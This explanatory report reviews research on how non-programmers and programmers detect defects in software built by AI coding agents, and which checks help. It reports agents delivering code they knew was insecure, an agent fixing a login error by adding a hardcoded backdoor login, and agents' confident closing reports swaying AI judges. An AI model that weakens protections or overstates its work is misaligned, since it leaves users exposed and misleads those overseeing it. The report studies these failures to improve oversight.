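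Stack Overflow's *A new worst coder has entered the chat* (2025) is a first-hand account of problems that a non-programmer missed. The writer, who had no programming skills, used the tool Bolt to build an application for reviewing bad bathrooms. The writer noticed error messages and saw that reviews would not upload, then pasted the messages back to Bolt for about 45 minutes until the application worked. Colleagues happily added reviews. But one with technical knowledge opened the browser's inspect feature, which shows what a page loads and sends, and saw that anyone could read the stored data. Friends who program found that the code was nearly impossible to follow and had no unit tests.

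Knowledge of the subject can matter just as much. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI models reviewed code with errors that broke a convention of a specialist field. Models that had not been told the convention found between 0% and 100% of the errors, depending on the model and on how obscure the convention was. One function estimated a rate between known values by a method that was wrong for its field. In all five reviews of that function, the model questioned whether the data were sorted and declared the function correct. The code was clean and logical, so nothing in it pointed to the error. A programmer who didn't know the convention would presumably have the same problem, although the experiment did not test people.

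### How Anthropic measured expertise and success

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) is the largest study of expertise in agentic coding. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read the transcripts and inferred each user's expertise and occupation, and whether the session succeeded.

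The model rated users' expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. The rating applies only to the task at hand, so an accountant who has never used Python but states exactly which rules a script must follow to reconcile accounts counts as an expert. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

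The model measured success by judging whether users had done what they set out to do. A success was "verified" only if the transcript also contained firm evidence of it, such as passing tests, a commit that matched the work, or the user's explicit confirmation.

Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. These rates are adjusted for the session's kind of work, subject, estimated value and month, and for the user's broad type of occupation. Novice sessions succeeded at least partly 77% of the time, compared with 91% to 92% for the more expert users. Novices also gave up more easily. When their sessions ran into trouble, 19% failed without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

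Part of the gap in verified success may come from how it was measured, because the same model inferred both expertise and success from one transcript. A user who asks Claude to run the tests looks more expert to that model, and the same request can produce the passing tests that verify a success. A novice with equally good code might never ask for tests, which would leave the success unverified. This objection applies less to the gap in partial success, because partial success doesn't require such evidence, but the model still inferred it from the same transcript as expertise.

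Occupation made less difference. In sessions that changed code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else 29%. Rates of at least partial success were almost equal, at 89% and 88%. Managers reached verified success slightly more often than software engineers. Anthropic notes that this may be because managers more often tell Claude when they have got what they asked for.

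Anthropic concludes that subject knowledge matters more than programming skill. The data support this only partly, because the expertise scale mixes the two. The scale's example of an expert is someone who knows the codebase and its technical environment deeply. Occupation is also a rough guide to software knowledge, since many scientists program, and people in other jobs who choose Claude Code may know more about software than their colleagues.

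### Why equal success does not show equal quality

None of the evidence behind a verified success can rule out hidden defects. A commit shows that someone accepted the code. A user's confirmation is an impression, so the tennis club's booking page would count as a verified success as soon as the secretary told the agent it worked. Passing tests are better evidence, but METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed.

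Suppose engineers and non-programmers each reach verified success in 30 of 100 sessions. Their success rates are the same even if 3 of the engineers' successes and 15 of the non-programmers' expose private data. Missing a defect can also improve a user's record, as with the SWE-chat scores, which count an objection as evidence of failure.

The near-equal success rates therefore show that people in many occupations can get an agent to produce something they accept. They don't show whether non-programmers' code is as good as programmers'. Anthropic says it could not measure real-world outcomes, including whether anyone later used the code.

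### Many people know that the code is often flawed

*Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) reviewed 101 blog posts, articles and other sources about vibe coding and extracted 518 accounts from them. Of the 114 accounts about code quality, 78 (68%) fell under "fast but flawed", meaning the code was useful for quick tasks but not fit for release. Another 22 described the code as fragile or error-prone, and only three described it as clean and well made.

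In the 132 accounts of how people checked the code, skipping checks was the most common practice, at 36%, followed by careful testing or editing by hand, at 29%. These are percentages of accounts rather than people, and one source could supply several accounts. Fawzy and colleagues probably raised the first figure by looking for sources with signs of vibe coding, such as little or no testing, and excluding experienced developers who had reviewed everything critically.

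The same researchers then turned the review's themes into a questionnaire. *From Prompting to Verification* surveyed 162 vibe coders in early 2026, 54 each of non-developers, novices and professionals. The table gives the median answers to four of the questionnaire's statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement, in short | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
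| AI code looks correct but hides deeper problems | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| I carefully test or review the code before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I send errors back to the AI instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The groups differed significantly only on the last two statements. They answered the other five statements about code quality similarly, though a survey of this size could easily miss small differences. About 45% of professionals said they always check the code before using it, and the only people who said they never do were non-developers.

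The similar answers about careful testing are harder to interpret, because careful testing can mean very different things. A professional may have read the code and written tests, while a non-developer may have clicked through every page. Both can truthfully say they were careful, but the non-developer could not have found a fault that doesn't appear on screen.

People who did more programming without AI reported checking more often and sending fewer errors back to the AI. After the researchers accounted for such programming and for experience with vibe coding, a person's group no longer predicted their answers. Practice may therefore matter more than job title, but the two are hard to separate because 46.3% of the non-developers never programmed without AI.

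The survey measured what people say they do and didn't test whether they could find faults, so it gives only indirect evidence of differences in ability. Its results may also apply less well to coding agents, because the most widely used tool was ChatGPT, at 75.3%.

People can also be aware of the risk without knowing where to look in their own code. A secretary who has read that many such applications leak data might log in again, see only the right bookings, and conclude that the page is safe. Choosing a check that could reveal the leak requires knowing how leaks happen.

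### Looking for a particular flaw

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested how non-programmers judge agent-built software with known defects. The closest, *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025), used data analyses instead of software. Its ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience in programming or data science. Each reviewed eight analyses of a fictional television maker's sales. An AI model, Llama 3.1 70B, had written and run the code, but participants saw only a plain-language account of the methods and results.

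Participants were warned on every task that the AI often makes mistakes and were asked to point out shortcomings, and the three best reviewers would earn a $6 bonus on top of $8. Even so, they caught no flaw consistently, and everyone missed some flaws that could have led to bad business decisions.

These marketing and sales professionals also missed flaws in their own field. In one analysis, the AI tried to explain sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays or the time of year, and most of the professionals did not object. In another, the AI looked for the best level of spending but considered only levels the company had already tried, and nobody pointed out that the company could spend more.

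Subject experts may therefore fail to use what they know when a problem is described in unfamiliar technical language. Participants were also better at criticising a step the AI had taken than at noticing one it had missed. This could matter for security, because Deng and colleagues traced vulnerabilities to protections that were forgotten, given lower priority than getting the application working, or never recognised as necessary.

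Clear presentation can help people notice simple flaws. In one task, the AI was supposed to find the effect of the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Half of the ten participants noticed. In a second survey, the researchers divided the explanation into clear steps, and eight out of nine noticed. When they also listed alternative methods at each step, only four out of nine did. These groups are very small, and clearer presentation does not always help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display of an agent's assumptions and the task's requirements. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

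Virk and Liu's results may not apply to finished software. The treasurer would see an invoice, which is easier to judge than a paragraph about statistical models, but would have no warning beside the invoice and no bonus for finding faults.

*Vibe Visualizing* (2026) suggests that people check very little without such prompting. Its participants, who were new to data visualization, made charts with ChatGPT and rated their satisfaction at 3.93 out of 5 on average. The researchers saw participants try to verify the data only three times, and participants mostly checked when a chart looked wrong. Noticing a problem didn't always help. One participant asked for a small change to make a chart easier to read and said the result "completely wrecked the entire chart".

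*From Prompt to Product* (Ortiz, Hill and colleagues, 2025) is the one large study in which people of mixed backgrounds judged agent-built applications, but the applications contained no planted defects for them to find. The 205 participants rated 288 applications from three tools. Their reports of whether an application appeared on the screen matched an automatic check in 88.2% of cases, so people can usually tell when an application doesn't load. Judging an application's quality was harder. Applications from Firebase Studio had the lowest average rating for ease of use when people saw them alone, but won the most ease-of-use comparisons when people saw two side by side. This fits Hsee's finding that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. Quome, a company that hosts applications, funded the study.

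### Who is likely to notice which defect

People can recognise some defects without expertise, but only if they take the step that reveals them, such as reloading a page or retesting a rule that worked earlier. In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable each build four web applications and then make several changes to them. They compared the results by hand with expectations they had written beforehand, and found 23 failures in applications that otherwise seemed to work. In all three image galleries, a user's saved favourites could turn into different pictures after the page reloaded. In all three conference schedules, the rule limiting each speaker to one slot disappeared after a later request to allow several speakers per slot.

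Table entries marked "study" are based on research, and those marked "case" are based on a single documented case. The others are inferences from what each person can see and is likely to try.

| Defect | Ordinary user | Subject expert | Programmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The application does not load | Likely (study) | Likely | Likely |
| Saved data change after a reload | Likely with regular use | Likely with regular use | Likely if they test for it |
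| A result breaks a rule of the subject | Unlikely | Possible, but often missed (study) | Unlikely unless someone states the rule |
| Strangers can read private data | Unlikely (case) | Unlikely | Likely if they check (case) |
| Two people can book the same hour at once | Unlikely until it happens | Unlikely until it happens | Possible if they read the code |
| The code is repetitive or hard to follow | Unlikely (case) | Unlikely | Likely if they read the code (study) |

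The evidence on the subject expert comes from the marketing and sales professionals, who read explanations instead of using software. All three entries marked "case" come from the bathroom application. The evidence on code that is hard to follow comes from METR's study, in which maintainers rejected some working changes for poor code quality.

The entries for programmers hold only if they look in the right place and recognise what they find, and they may not. In the experiment described earlier, programmers approved about half of the faulty assertions they saw. Recognising security flaws takes further knowledge. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) surveyed developers about editors that suggest a programmer's next change, and many who had met insecure suggestions could not reliably recognise them. Experienced programmers without security knowledge rarely spotted such flaws, and security training barely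 helped people with too little practical experience.

Programming experience seems to help people write secure software. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, asked 159 developers to build a small web application with user accounts. Some used no AI, while others used the free or paid version of Google's Gemini. Two researchers scored each result from 0 to 5 for avoiding common vulnerabilities. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code, while using Gemini made no significant difference. All the participants were developers and knew that security mattered in the task, so the gap between a programmer and the club's secretary could be larger. The experiment also didn't test whether people can find flaws in an agent's work.

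People who can't program can still find and remove many defects. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026) describes a team of one developer and one non-developer, with the non-developer doing about 80% of the work. They tested a database application built by an agent and had the AI fix the defects they found, repeating this four times until they considered the application almost free of bugs. This was their own judgment, so it couldn't account for defects they both missed.

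## Which checks find the defects that delegators miss?

In the worked example, the delegator approved 90.5 of the agent's 100 results, and 24 of those had a serious hidden defect. Suppose a further check of the approved results catches 70% of the defective ones but wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It flags 16.8 of the 24 defective results and 6.65 of the 66.5 sound ones. The delegator then uses only the 67.05 results that pass, of which 7.2 are defective, so the defective share falls from 26.5% to about 10.7%.

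The value of a second check with the same two rates depends on which defects it misses.

| Checks after the delegator's approval | Defective results left | Sound results left | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 66.5 | 26.5% |
| One | 7.2 | 59.9 | 10.7% |
| Two with independent errors | 2.2 | 53.9 | 3.9% |
| Two that find the same defects hard | 4.3 | 53.9 | 7.4% |
| Two with identical errors | 7.2 | 59.9 | 10.7% |

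The 7.4% figure is for a case in which half of the defects are easy to find and half are hard. Each check catches all the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, which is still 70% overall. But the first check leaves only hard defects, so the second catches just 40% of what remains, even though neither check influences the other. For example, a fault in how two simultaneous bookings interact may be hard for anyone to see, so two quite different reviewers can both miss it.

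Adding checks also adds false alarms. Two independent checks hold back 12.6 of the 66.5 sound results, and someone has to look into each of them. With a better agent, a larger share of the warnings is false. If the agent leaves defects in only 5 tasks of 100, the delegator approves 4 defective results and 90.25 sound ones, and the first check flags 2.8 of the defective results and about 9 of the sound ones. About three in four warnings are then false, compared with fewer than three in ten for the original agent.

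### Asking for security in the request

The easiest precaution is to warn the agent about security weaknesses before it writes any code. Zhao and colleagues tried this on SusVibes, the benchmark in which agents rebuild features that human programmers had originally written with vulnerabilities. Besides the general reminder from the main experiments, they tested two stronger kinds of help on SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4. In one trial, the agent read a list of the weaknesses in the benchmark, picked the ones that seemed relevant and wrote the feature with those in mind. In the other, the researchers told it exactly which weakness to avoid.

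| Help with security | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 45.2% |
| Agent picks likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% | 35.5% |
| Researchers name the weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 40.3% |

Both kinds of help added only five or six secure solutions among the 186 tasks, which could be chance. Even when the agent was told the weakness, about 73% of its working solutions failed the security tests. The list helped so little partly because the agent used it badly. It picked an average of 7.2 weaknesses per task, when about one applied, and still often left out the right one.

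Picking from the list reduced the number of insecure working solutions by 18, but the total number of working solutions also fell by 13. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the agent concentrated on security and neglected other requirements. This trade is better than it sounds for someone who judges software by running it, because they would notice a broken feature but usually not a vulnerability.

Deng and colleagues got a much larger effect from a much vaguer request. In the trial where three versions of GPT-5.6 redid 70 tasks that had led to vulnerabilities, they also varied the request and the agent's instructions. Each run started from the project as it was before the flaw appeared. The baseline was GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle version, with a short request in non-expert language, and every other setting changed one thing. They ran each setting 210 times, three for each vulnerability, and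 checked by hand whether the flaw had come back.

| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the vulnerability returned |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Ask for code that is "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Add a set of security instructions to the agent | 11.9% |
| Ask for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Ask the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Give detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

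Asking for production-ready code reduced these vulnerabilities about as much as a check that catches 57% of them would. Assuming the runs are independent, the drop is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Asking for well-structured code or a self-review had effects too small to distinguish from zero.

The phrase probably works because it brings in requirements that the delegator did not know to state. When vulnerabilities came from such hidden security rules, the share of runs in which the flaw returned fell from 24.2% to 6.1%. The phrase did not help when instructions were explicitly unsafe. In those cases the flaw returned in three of 12 runs, up from one in 12, but 12 runs are too few to show a real increase.

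In the trial, detailed technical instructions worsened results for all seven causes of vulnerability. Deng and colleagues concluded from the agents' records that agents followed a detailed specification more literally and used less of their own judgement about security. The result applies to the instructions they wrote, none of which mentioned the security requirement. A specification that stated who may read each table might have the opposite effect.

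Several differences could explain why a vague phrase helped here when an exact warning barely helped on SusVibes. The model was newer, and the projects were much smaller than SusVibes's average of 236,000 lines. The scoring also differed, because Deng and colleagues recorded only whether the flaw returned. A run that avoided the flaw by failing to build the feature properly would still have counted as a success for the prompt. SusVibes also ran functional tests, and much of the apparent gain in security there came from code that no longer worked.

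In 90 of the 434 runs in which a vulnerability returned, the agent's record mentioned the risk, but the agent delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment. Those warnings would be useful to someone who reads and understands them. In the other 79% of these runs, the record did not mention the risk.

### Changing the set-up around the model

Deng and colleagues changed the agent's set-up by adding a "skill", a packaged set of instructions on making code secure (the second change in their table). This worked almost as well as asking for production-ready code, but its effect depended on how the flaw arose. With the skill, flaws from protections that covered only part of a program recurred in one run of 30 instead of four. Flaws from temporary gaps that nobody closed before release recurred in six runs of 21 with or without it. These counts are small, but the pattern makes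 sense if such instructions direct the agent's attention to the code at hand and do little to remind it of tasks it has postponed.

The choice of set-up also mattered on SusVibes, though less. Zhao and colleagues compared three set-ups on the tasks that all three had solved, so that none would look more secure just because it had solved easier tasks. Of those solutions, 23.3% were secure with SWE-agent, 20.1% with OpenHands and 17.4% with Claude Code.

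Changing the model made a larger difference, and the model that solved the most tasks wrote the least secure code. On tasks that all four models solved, 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 18.3% of Claude Sonnet 4's. All four models are from 2025, so this ranking is out of date. The models also differed in their strengths, with Kimi K2 doing better on cryptography and Gemini 3 Pro on access control. These differences matter more for checking, because they suggest that a second model may catch some of the first one's mistakes.

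### Explicit criteria for a second attempt

A general request to look again had almost no effect in Deng and colleagues' trial. Shi and colleagues tested a more specific kind of feedback in November 2026. They collected 20,000 records from June and July of people working with coding agents, selected 129 tasks and rebuilt the files and software each person had started with. Agents then did the tasks again, and an AI judge scored the results.

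Experts defined 11 criteria, each scored 0, 1 or 2. Accuracy made up 50% of the total, code quality 35% and user experience 15%. For seven of the criteria, the judge read the code. For the other four, which included whether the program ran and whether its data were authentic, it also needed evidence from the running program. Other agents turned the weaknesses the judge found into instructions for revision, and the original agent tried to fix its work.

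Scores rose by an average of 10.05 percentage points across 19 combinations of model and set-up. The largest gain was 19.28 points, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code.

Part of that gain may have little to do with quality, because the same criteria guided the revision and scored it. If the judge wrongly marks down a booking page for lacking a progress bar, the agent adds one and the score goes up. The researchers compared the judge's scores with human ones and found that they differed too much at first. After several rounds of adjustment, the judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but only on some of the criteria. Comparing scores before and after revision also can't show how much of the gain came from the criteria and how much from having a second attempt.

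Even so, the result suggests that agents can repair many weaknesses once someone points them out. The judge applies the same 11 criteria to every result, whether or not the delegator would have thought of them. A defect that none of the criteria covers would remain after the revision.

### Tests, scanners and proofs

Tests are more useful when their author hasn't seen the code. Suppose the agent wrongly assumes that a cancelled booking should stay in the calendar. If it also writes the tests, it may write one that expects this, and the test will pass. Someone who writes tests from the club's rules alone would expect the hour to be free again, though their tests still cover only the cases they think of.

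In METR's study of maintainers, about 66 of 100 agent-written changes were unacceptable after the adjustment for strict reviewers. Of those 66, 42 had failed separately written tests, a catch rate of 64%, close to the 70% in the worked example. The rate is probably lower for other software, because experienced programmers wrote these tests for mature projects. METR also counted every change that failed the tests as unacceptable, so the study can't measure how often tests reject acceptable changes.

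Tests can be very effective at catching a flaw that their author already knows about. On SusVibes, a few security tests per task exposed most of the insecure solutions, but programmers had written most of those tests while repairing the flaws they check for. The tennis club has no record of past break-ins on which to base such tests.

Static analysis checks code without anyone having to write tests or run the program. It suits flaws with a recognisable pattern, such as a visitor's input going straight into a database command (a form of injection), a password left in a file, or an outdated component with a published flaw. In the 200 audited applications, injection made up 16.8% of the vulnerabilities, and flaws in outside components or in the handling of secrets affected 28.0% of the applications.

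Broken access control, which made up 28.6% of the vulnerabilities, is harder for scanners to detect. A command that fetches a member's telephone number is ordinary code, and only the club's rules determine who may run it. A scanner can flag a table that has no access rules if someone has written a check for that, but it generally can't determine whether an existing rule is correct. Deng and colleagues considered conventional tools poorly suited to such varied applications and relied mainly on AI auditors, some of which also ran scanners.

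Scanners also raise many false alarms. SecureVibeBench reports a manual review of flagged code that classified about half of it as harmless and only 11.4% as truly vulnerable. A programmer can sort through such a list in an afternoon, but the secretary would probably have to ask the agent which warnings matter, so the check would no longer be independent.

Formal proof is the most thorough check for the properties it covers. Someone writes a precise specification, such as "no court ever has two bookings for the same hour", and a program checks a mathematical proof that the code obeys it for every possible input. That includes cases that five test bookings could miss, such as simultaneous clicks if the specification allows for those.

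But a proof shows only that the program meets its specification. A page with a proven booking rule may still show everyone's telephone number. The proof also depends on assumptions, such as that the database works as documented. And somebody must judge whether the specification is right, which isn't easy even for programmers. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers accepted about half of the faulty one-line conditions. No trial yet appears to have measured how much formal proof reduces defects in ordinary applications that agents build for non-programmers.

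### Review by another AI

An AI reviewer reads code and reports what seems wrong. Unlike most scanners, it can use the rest of a program to infer what a missing rule should be.

In the audit by Deng and colleagues, two AI reviewers, Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6) and GitHub Copilot (running GPT-5.3-Codex), took an average of 39 minutes of computing time per application and produced about 56 reports for each. Merging duplicates left around 11 suspected flaws per application, and only slightly more than half were real.

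Another agent removed most of the false alarms, partly by trying harmless attacks on the live applications. The two human reviewers confirmed 92% of the suspected flaws that remained, compared with 56% of the list before this step. An attempted attack is better evidence than a second opinion because it directly tests whether the application exposes the data. However, the reviewers saw only the flaws that remained, so the study doesn't show how many real ones the agent removed.

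To measure misses, the researchers also ran the whole procedure on Juice Shop, a practice application with deliberate security flaws, and it found 95.7% of the known ones. It would probably find a smaller share in unfamiliar software. Juice Shop is public and widely discussed, so the models may have seen many of its flaws in training, although some became public only later. The figure also combines the results of four audits, so a delegator who asks one agent for one audit should expect to miss more.

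An AI reviewer may also repeat the mistakes of the agent that wrote the code. Deng and colleagues name this as a possible bias in their audit, because Claude Code had built many of the applications it examined. They added the second agent partly for that reason.

Their trial of prompts and set-ups gives some idea of how consistently an agent repeats its errors. It covered 560 combinations of a vulnerability and a setting, with three identical runs of each. If the flaw had been equally likely to return in every run under a given setting, about 54% of the combinations would have had the flaw in one or two of the three runs, but only 22% did. Agents therefore tended to fail on the same tasks each time, so running the same agent again would reveal far fewer errors than if the runs were independent. These were errors in writing code, but a reviewer that uses the same model may well overlook the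 same things.

Using different models doesn't guarantee independent reviews either, because they may all lack the same knowledge. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, AI models that had not been told a specialist convention could miss every error that broke it. Advani's five AI judges all relied on confident closing language. An AI reviewer should therefore do better if it gets the code and the original request but not the first agent's account of its work.

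### How human review changes when agents write more

Human reviewers can object when work conflicts with things that nobody wrote down, such as a project's conventions or its plans for next year. METR's maintainers found core failures in code that had passed every test. But they also rejected 32% of the human-written changes that their projects had previously merged. If all those changes were sound, their false-alarm rate was more than three times the one in the worked example.

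People can review only so much code, though, and agents produce much more of it. Chen and Stratton found that agents led to longer reviews, more comments and more requests for revision. They used about 300 million records of work at 718 firms, including code changes, task lists and calendar entries. Because the firms adopted AI tools at different times, they could compare how work changed at firms that had just adopted the tools with how it changed at firms that had not yet adopted them. The gains in coding productivity did not fully carry over into finished software, and for agents, Chen and Stratton attribute this to the slower reviews.

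More comments and revisions suggest that reviewers at these firms were still reading the code and finding things to correct, while longer reviews could mean only that work was waiting in a queue. The comments and revisions are therefore evidence that human review catches problems in agents' work, though they don't show how serious the problems were or how many reviewers missed.

The gap between code and finished software also appears in open-source work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and estimated that three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, had together raised commits by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by only 30%. That is about 2.2 times as many commits per release (2.8 / 1.3). Review is one plausible reason, but smaller commits or work that people never intended to release would have the same effect.

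Teams have responded by using AI for review as well, but this hasn't removed the burden. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, a survey of 2,590 people published in November 2026, found that 82% had used AI to review code and only 1% had no experience of AI review. It also compared four measures of such use with how much difficulty respondents had with the volume of code to review. The results did not support the idea that AI review eliminates the problem, but they don't show that it is useless, because the most overloaded teams may also be the keenest to try it.

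Overloaded reviewers may also become less careful. At the company that doubled its output, people reviewed a smaller share of changes and commented on fewer of them. He and colleagues regard that company as an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limits on how much staff could spend on the tools, so other companies may have changed less.

In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after the projects began using agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened in a control group of 228 developers in projects without agent activity, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development rather than to agents.

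The comparison makes a direct effect of working alongside agents less likely, but it can't completely rule out AI as a cause, because developers in the control projects may have used AI in ways that left no trace there. Developers in projects with agents also tested slightly more and wrote change descriptions that were 76.8% longer. A longer description could help a reviewer, or it could be another confident account written by an agent.

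Chen and Stratton's reviewers asked for more revisions, while Awan's became more permissive. Chen and Stratton studied firms, where employers can require careful review, and Awan studied public projects. Both results could hold if reviewers stay thorough only when they are paid for their time.

### Can agents replace human review?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026), a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, argues that AI agents can take over most code review. The paper lists four goals of review: finding defects, enforcing standards, passing on knowledge and keeping a team informed. Monperrus argues that agents can serve all four faster and more cheaply than people, while developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on reviews. The paper rates the common compromise, where agents write code and people approve it, as the worst option, because people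 can't keep up and end up approving changes without properly checking them. Monperrus proposes that independent agents review most changes, while people handle high-risk changes, new architecture, areas where the law requires a responsible human, and cases where an agent reports that it is unsure.

The criticism of human review is the best-supported part of this argument. Reviewers are a bottleneck, they comment less than they used to, and even attentive programmers approve many errors that look plausible. If a reviewer only glances at 2,000 lines, their approval adds almost no assurance beyond the agent's own tests.

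The evidence that agents review as well as people is weaker. Monperrus cites agents' rapid progress on SWE-bench, but that benchmark measures writing code, and METR's maintainers would have rejected many of the changes that passed it. Monperrus also cites research in which AI reviewers detected the same categories of defect as human reviewers, though two reviewers can both find security flaws and still differ greatly in how many they find. The claimed advantage that agents' reviews are "deterministic" is also hard to reconcile with Deng and colleagues' trial, where identical runs led to different results in 22% of combinations.

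Monperrus raises two objections to the proposal. A model may silently approve a change where a person with doubts would usually voice them, and a reviewer from the same model family as the author may share its blind spots. The suggested remedies are to train reviewers to express uncertainty and to require several different reviewers to all agree before a change is accepted.

With the worked example's numbers, such a panel of three independent reviewers who each miss 30% of defects would miss only 2.7%. If half of the defects are hard for all three, as in the 7.4% case, the panel would miss 10.8%, four times as many. If each reviewer also objects to 10% of sound work, the panel would hold back 27% of it. Each additional reviewer catches fewer hard defects than the last, while false alarms keep rising.

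Calling in people only when an agent is unsure can also miss defects that the agent doesn't suspect. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, a function estimated a rate by the wrong method, but the AI reviewer never questioned the method, so this policy would not have brought in a person who knew the convention.

The evidence therefore supports handing much of the search for ordinary defects to agents, particularly where they can prove a flaw by exploiting it, but not removing people from decisions about what the software is supposed to do. Monperrus's own exception for high-risk changes is broader than it may seem. In a booking page, the code that decides who can read members' data may be only a few lines long and look routine, so someone has to mark it as high-risk before the agent begins.

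## What can a delegator do who cannot read code?

Suppose the owner of a small clinic asks a coding agent to build an application where patients book appointments and pay a €20 deposit. The owner can't read code but knows which mistakes would hurt patients. Some would be far worse than any at the tennis club. Deng and colleagues found a live healthcare platform, built by an AI agent, that exposed a large volume of customer information. Another flaw let an attacker take full control of the platform's server.

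### Conditions written before the work starts

Before the agent begins, the owner writes down what the application must do and what must never happen:

- A patient can see, change and cancel only their own appointments.
- Nobody can see any appointment without logging in.
- Two patients can never hold the same appointment.
- The application never takes a deposit without recording a booking, and never takes it twice.
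- When a patient cancels, the time becomes free again.

An owner who writes a list in advance can compare the finished application with it. Without one, the owner can easily judge only what is on the screen and, like the marketing and sales professionals who reviewed AI analyses, overlook what is missing.

The owner should describe outcomes and leave the technical methods to the agent. In one project that Deng and colleagues examined, the written instructions told the agent to protect a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which only shifts each character by a place or two. The agent followed the instructions, and the key was exposed. In their trial, detailed technical instructions also made flaws more likely, while asking for code "ready for production" made them less likely. The owner can add that phrase to a request without knowing how to code.

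Some evidence suggests that a written list of expectations helps. FlowCheck found its 23 failures by comparing agent-built applications with such a list. But it had no comparison group without a list, and a clinic owner might write a worse list than the one it used. The owner's list also can't cover a danger the owner never thought of, such as a reminder email with the reason for the visit in its subject line.

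### Trying to break the application

The owner creates two patient accounts with invented names, Anna and Ben. The owner books an appointment as Anna and copies the web address of the confirmation page, then logs in as Ben in a different browser and opens that address. If Anna's appointment appears, the application has failed the first condition. The owner also changes any number in the address, tries the address again without logging in, and tries to open the staff calendar as Ben.

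Next, the owner tests wrong or unusual inputs by trying to book a date in the past, entering a name with an apostrophe, pasting a page of text into the telephone number field and clicking the booking button twice. For payments, the owner uses the payment company's test mode, which moves no real money, and closes the window after paying but before the confirmation appears. The owner can then compare the payment company's own list of payments with the bookings in the application and easily spot a payment without a booking or two payments for one booking.

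These tests can reveal missing access checks in the pages themselves, badly handled inputs and payment faults. They can't rule out the access-rule flaw found in Lovable's applications, because Ben might see only his own appointments while the whole table is open to anyone with the public key. Some outside scanners look for this flaw. Abbi Labs, for example, offers to test whether someone can use an application's public key to read its tables (*Security monitoring for AI-built apps*). The case for the two-account test rests mostly on how such flaws work rather than on measurements of how many of them owners find.

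The owner should repeat the tests after every repair, because an agent may remove an error by weakening a protection. In one of the audited applications, an agent responded to a login error by adding a second way to log in, with a username and password written into the code. When Deng and colleagues had agents redo tasks that had led to flaws of this kind, the flaw returned in 13 of 27 runs with an ordinary request and in 7 of 27 with the "ready for production" request. Repeating the two-account test would catch a repair that let Ben see Anna's appointments, but it would not reveal the second login. A person or tool that reads the code would have to look for that.

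### Evidence that the owner can rerun

The agent will probably finish by reporting that everything works. The owner can instead ask for a set of tests, one for each condition on the list, that run with one click and give results in plain language. One line might read "Ben opens Anna's appointment: refused".

The agent can also write tests for things the owner can't do by hand. For example, it can check for double bookings with a test that sends 50 requests for the same appointment at once. The owner runs the test on a copy of the application and checks the calendar, which should show exactly one booking.

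A person who can't read code can still find out whether a test detects the error it is meant to catch. For example, the owner of a booking application can ask the agent to remove the rule against double bookings from a copy of the application and run the test for that rule again. If the test still passes, it doesn't check the rule. This method doesn't reveal whether the agent misunderstood what the owner wanted, because the same agent wrote the application and the test and may have made the same mistake in both.

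The owner can also search the project's files for TODO and FIXME, which programmers and agents often use to mark unfinished work, and ask the agent what remains to be done at each place. Deng and colleagues rated 90% of the vulnerabilities from such forgotten tasks as critical or high severity. The search finds only the gaps that somebody marked, and the agent's answers still need checking.

Tools could do some of this work by turning a sentence such as "patients see only their own appointments" into a check and explaining the result. *From Prompting to Verification* recommends that coding tools point out errors unprompted, explain them and signal uncertainty to less experienced users. The recommendation is based on a survey of how people work, and the researchers did not test any such tool.

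In the experiments described earlier, clearer displays did not always make people more accurate. A plain-language check for the clinic should therefore show something the owner can confirm, such as the page Ben sees, and not only a sentence saying his access was refused.

### A second agent that hasn't seen the report

Fawzy and colleagues reviewed accounts by people who use AI coding tools and found that many ask the tool that wrote the code to check it too. A separate agent, preferably with a different model, is more likely to notice something the first one missed. The owner can give it the code and the list of conditions but withhold the first agent's report, since confident closing language can sway AI judges.

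The request should also name areas to inspect. Deng and colleagues suggest that the agent do a final self-check before release, covering postponed tasks, logins and access rights, the handling of inputs, and secrets such as passwords. In their trial, however, a general request for a self-check had almost no effect. The list could be more useful to an agent that didn't write the code.

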